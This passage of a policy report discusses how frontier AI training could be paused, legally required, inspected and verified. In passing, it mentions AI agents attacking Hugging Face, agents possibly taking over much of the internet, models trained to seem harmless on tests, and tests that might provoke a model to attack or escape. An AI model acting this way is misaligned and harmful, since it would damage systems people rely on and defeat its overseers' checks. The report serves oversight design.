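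They also leave open what makes two models "similar". Suppose one company's model learns to exploit unknown software flaws during reinforcement learning (RL) on programming tasks. A rival's model trained with the same amount of computation but little RL of that kind might lack the ability, while a smaller model with the right RL might have it. A rule based on size would stop the rival's run but not the smaller model's.

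### From public pressure to a legal duty

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who tells the other developers | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | The developer, by publishing its results | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developer | The developers together |
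| Mutual auditor | One auditor that they all hire | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start and the one they like least. They had no empirical evidence when they wrote, but some emerged in August 2026, when OpenAI paused work on Astra and Anthropic did not follow. Anthropic may have been right that its own models didn't need a pause, but the episode shows that a public warning doesn't by itself make rivals stop.

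Under a pausing agreement, developers would sign a contract and pay a penalty if they broke it. A company with a very profitable model might pay rather than pause, so Alaga and Schuett suggest tying the penalty to revenue. The Frontier Model Forum could also require its members to promise to pause.

They consider a mutual auditor the best compromise between what would help and what companies might accept. All the models would face the same tests, and the testers would have less reason to be lenient. But developers may not trust one auditor with a decision that could cost them billions of dollars. Letting each company choose its own auditor would make agreement easier, but a company that had fallen behind might then try to trigger a pause to catch up.

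In the long run, they want the law to require both the tests and the pause. They concede that legislation is slow, that companies may lobby to weaken it, and that a regulator may be reluctant to enforce it. But only a legal duty gives elected institutions a say.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts may not accept safety or another public benefit as a defence.

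They suggest several ways to lower the legal risk. Each developer could commit to pausing, without discussing it with the others. Developers could report a dangerous ability without mentioning their plans. An auditor or regulator could pass on the warning, so that competitors never speak to each other. Using an intermediary doesn't entirely remove the risk, because US courts can treat separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement if the competitors knew they were acting together.

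The issue reached a court in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of what subscribers buy.

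The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among rivals, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By their argument, OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay were lawful, and a pause required by statute would be too.

There seems to be little public evidence of such an agreement. Executives can praise an essay on the same day without agreeing to do anything. The plaintiffs also point to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. That is a request to a government, which the plaintiffs say they accept. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing a joint pause in detail.

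Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for a waiver. They are unlikely to get one soon. Huamani reports that President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. A law that orders each company to stop under stated conditions would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys it has not agreed to anything with its rivals.

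### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and he thought the models that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the danger, whereas slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

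His September plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

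In November, Amodei turned this into an outline for US legislation with five parts. Lifland, whose estimates of the effect of Anthropic's delay appear in an earlier section, quotes the main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or start to use one internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
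- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future frontier models for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
- The government could block the training or release of a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a government power to block dangerous deployments, with protections against misuse. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also meet a size test, such as earning over $500 million from AI, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, compared the idea to aviation, where an aircraft must pass an inspection before it enters service. By November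 he wanted the power to cover training and internal use as well, with a defined procedure to prevent officials from acting secretly or arbitrarily.

The outline leaves a gap in the earlier example. If a test on day 60 reveals a dangerous ability, the last required risk assessment took place when training began, and the next is not due until staff start using the model. The embedded evaluators would have to fill this gap. In September, Amodei described their role as including the examination of training methods as well as finished models, so they could see the test result the same day. But they would need the right to report it directly to the agency that can block the run.

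The waiting period also needs a clear starting point. If it ran from the end of training on 9 July, the model could not help build its successor until some time between 7 September and 7 October. But staff might already have used the day-60 checkpoint for research in June. A law should therefore ban research use of unfinished versions too, or the developer could get the most useful weeks of research use before the wait begins.

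Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Companies would still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the new rules.

### What OpenAI wants

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, 30 November. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the capability limit as one for AI companies to agree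 on together. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of accepting no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone independent judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but fair if each company judges its own. Downes also notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, the measure of prediction error from the section on testing, as a standard for measuring progress. Perplexity would be a poor trigger for stopping a run, because RL can teach a model to attack software without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

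OpenAI has been more willing than Anthropic to start without new law. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI was already writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. He criticized older company policies for focusing on the release of finished models and neglecting what happens during development.

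OpenAI also wants governments to build up their own expertise. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September, calls for compatible national and international standards, common measurements, and shared procedures for reporting incidents. An earlier OpenAI blueprint would strengthen the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation so it could evaluate frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint for presenting obligations as a list when they have to be met in order, and for not stating their prerequisites. Any power to block training would have the same problem, since an agency can't fairly stop a run over a test result until it has a test it trusts and people who can run it.

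The US government has adopted something much weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive because the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But an evaluator whom a company admits voluntarily may still have no power to stop a run they object to.

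### Should AI companies set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and that competition makes the risks worse. But he objects that Amodei leads the company winning the race, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit that company and can be revised whenever they get in its way. Karpf thinks an industry should not design its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

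Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government forces them to and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If it pays the evaluators similar salaries, they depend on the company, and if someone else pays them a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse.

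METR's work at Anthropic partly answers this objection, because METR took no payment and criticised the company publicly. But Anthropic's redactions support Karpf's point about authority. Amodei's November outline answers the objection better, because companies would have to use evaluators and the government could block a run, but it leaves open who would pay the evaluators. A levy on the companies, collected and spent by the regulator, would mean evaluators no longer depended directly on those companies for money. Barring evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after evaluating it would weaken their incentive to please it.

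Karpf also wants regulators to use the powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could be much more aggressive in holding companies liable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own. Liability is particularly weak when an unfinished model hasn't yet caused any harm to sue over. It also does little to deter a catastrophe so large that the company could never pay for it.

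### Would a stop help rivals or protect the leaders?

Opponents of a pause often argue that China would use the time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett replied in 2023 that pauses would be short, that US export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models because they feared their government's reaction. The last reason looks weak now that the US government treats Chinese developers as serious competitors. Amodei relies on the chip controls instead, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

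A stop's effect on a company's lead depends on how long it lasts and who else must stop. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and is the only one required to stop, a two-week pause would use up about 15% of its lead, and a 90-day wait would use up nearly all of it. A short emergency stop can therefore reasonably apply to one company, but a long waiting period needs to cover every close competitor.

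The opposite worry is that stops would protect the leading companies. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since several teams would have to cooperate to fake an alarm. A safer approach is to stop only the model that failed and require rivals to test their own models within a few days, because a company that raised a false alarm would then mainly delay its own model.

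Licences can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford the lawyers and tests. A size test like Anthropic's would exempt small firms, but it would also miss any with an unusually dangerous model. If the agency has evidence of serious danger, it should therefore be able to extend the rules to a particular developer.

As with Anthropic's delay, staff may keep improving algorithms during a pause, and the next run may then produce a sudden jump in ability. Alaga and Schuett propose restricting capability research during a pause and limiting how far safety work may improve the model, because techniques such as training from human feedback improve safety and capability at once. An inspector would find it much harder to check that developers are following these restrictions than to check that a cluster is idle.

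### Is slowing down at home enough?

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but doesn't go nearly far enough. He thinks safety research needs many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. If China refused one, he would want the United States to resume AI development as slowly as it could without losing the lead, while trying to slow China down.

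The disagreement depends largely on how long the safety research will take. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, domestic rules might give US companies much of the time they need, but they couldn't if the research takes ten years. Both estimates are guesses because nobody has solved the problem, so a sensible government would prepare for the longer one while passing the domestic rules.

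Lifland also disagrees about what to limit. He supports a government power to block training, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. He would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research. A cap gives officials a number to check, although they would have to distinguish computation used for research from computation used to serve customers. It would slow both harmless and dangerous research, and it would not detect a dangerous ability in a run below the cap.

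### What outsiders can verify

Governments could go beyond these proposals by requiring permission for each large run, placing inspectors who can stop a run, or building limits into chips and treaties. The table compares the evidence each option would need.

| Design | Evidence about computation | Evidence about abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before a run | Chip contracts, model size and planned data | Forecasts only |
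| Permission that expires during a run | Chip logs and saved checkpoints | Tests of the latest checkpoint |
| Inspectors inside the company | Current logs and job schedules | Test results on the day they arrive |
| Limits built into chips | Tamper-resistant counters and records of who has the chips | None |
| International limits | A register of chips, site visits and a search for hidden data centres | None, unless countries also allow tests |

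An inspector can start by counting chips, which gives a firm upper limit on the computation used without any access to the model. The earlier run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used about 13,900 chips for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed. Even at full speed, those chips could not have exceeded 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time.

To check the developer's figure, the inspector could choose two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them, and see whether the resulting weights nearly match the second checkpoint. The inspector would need the training data and some spare chips, but only for a small part of the run. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the company supplying the chips could also compare a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the file changes, to confirm that the model in use is the one that testers examined. Because the weights change constantly during training, the developer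 would have to record a new hash for each checkpoint.

Hidden runs are harder to rule out. At the same speed, a developer could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year with only about 1,060 chips, or 10^26 with about 10,600. An international limit of 10^25 FLOP would require countries to track quite small clusters, including chips bought before the agreement. Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. A model that generates attempts for RL uses chips in much the same way as one that answers customers, so inspectors could not distinguish the two by power consumption alone.

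Governments could use existing hardware to enforce a stop. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off a customer that kept training. This wouldn't work against a developer that owns its data centres. Alaga and Schuett also mention future hardware that would run only models an auditor had approved, though someone would still have to decide which models to approve.

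None of these methods measures a capability directly, so evaluators would have to test the checkpoint. If the model failed at a dangerous task, that would still be weak evidence of safety (see the section on testing), especially if the developer had trained it to seem harmless on that test. Private test questions and long tests with human participants make cheating harder, but a test can be dangerous if it encourages the model to attack or escape. A treaty could therefore limit computation with reasonable confidence, but limiting a particular ability would depend on countries letting foreign inspectors test their unfinished models.

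That kind of access is a long way off. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. A hotline could carry a warning after an unexpected incident, but it would not let either country check the other's training runs. Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, thinks the approach works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

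### Permission for the expected, inspectors for surprises

Requiring permission suits a run that is expected to cross the threshold, because an agency has time to review it beforehand. Suppose the review takes 60 days. A developer that applies when it commits its chips on 1 March would get an answer on 30 April, 29 days after its planned start, so it should apply earlier, when it begins to plan the run. The agency would check the planned computation, the forecast and the safety case.

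In the forecasting example, the 27% chance of crossing the threshold would not justify refusing permission. The agency should approve training up to the safety buffer on day 44 and require the safeguards to be ready by then. The developer could continue only after an inspector had watched a test of the checkpoint. Granting permission in stages lets the agency stop the run at that point without having to prove an emergency.

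Requiring permission before a run is much less useful when an ability appears unexpectedly, because the agency approved the run based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. If a test on day 60 reveals the ability and officials take two weeks to respond, the run will have used 23% more computation by then. A coordinated pause is also too slow for the first response, because the auditor would have to decide which other models were similar.

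An inspector inside the company could order a stop the same day. The order should cover only the dangerous stage of training and lapse after 72 hours unless the agency confirms it. In the example with 100,000 chips, even stopping the whole run for 72 hours would cost $14.4 million. The short limit protects the company from an overcautious inspector, and the agency can use the three days to arrange a second test and decide whether to warn other developers.

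The inspector needs a legal right to see the test results and logs, and the company must not be able to revoke it. The agency should also have to approve the resumption of any run it has stopped, since outsiders had the least influence over the decision to resume in 2026.
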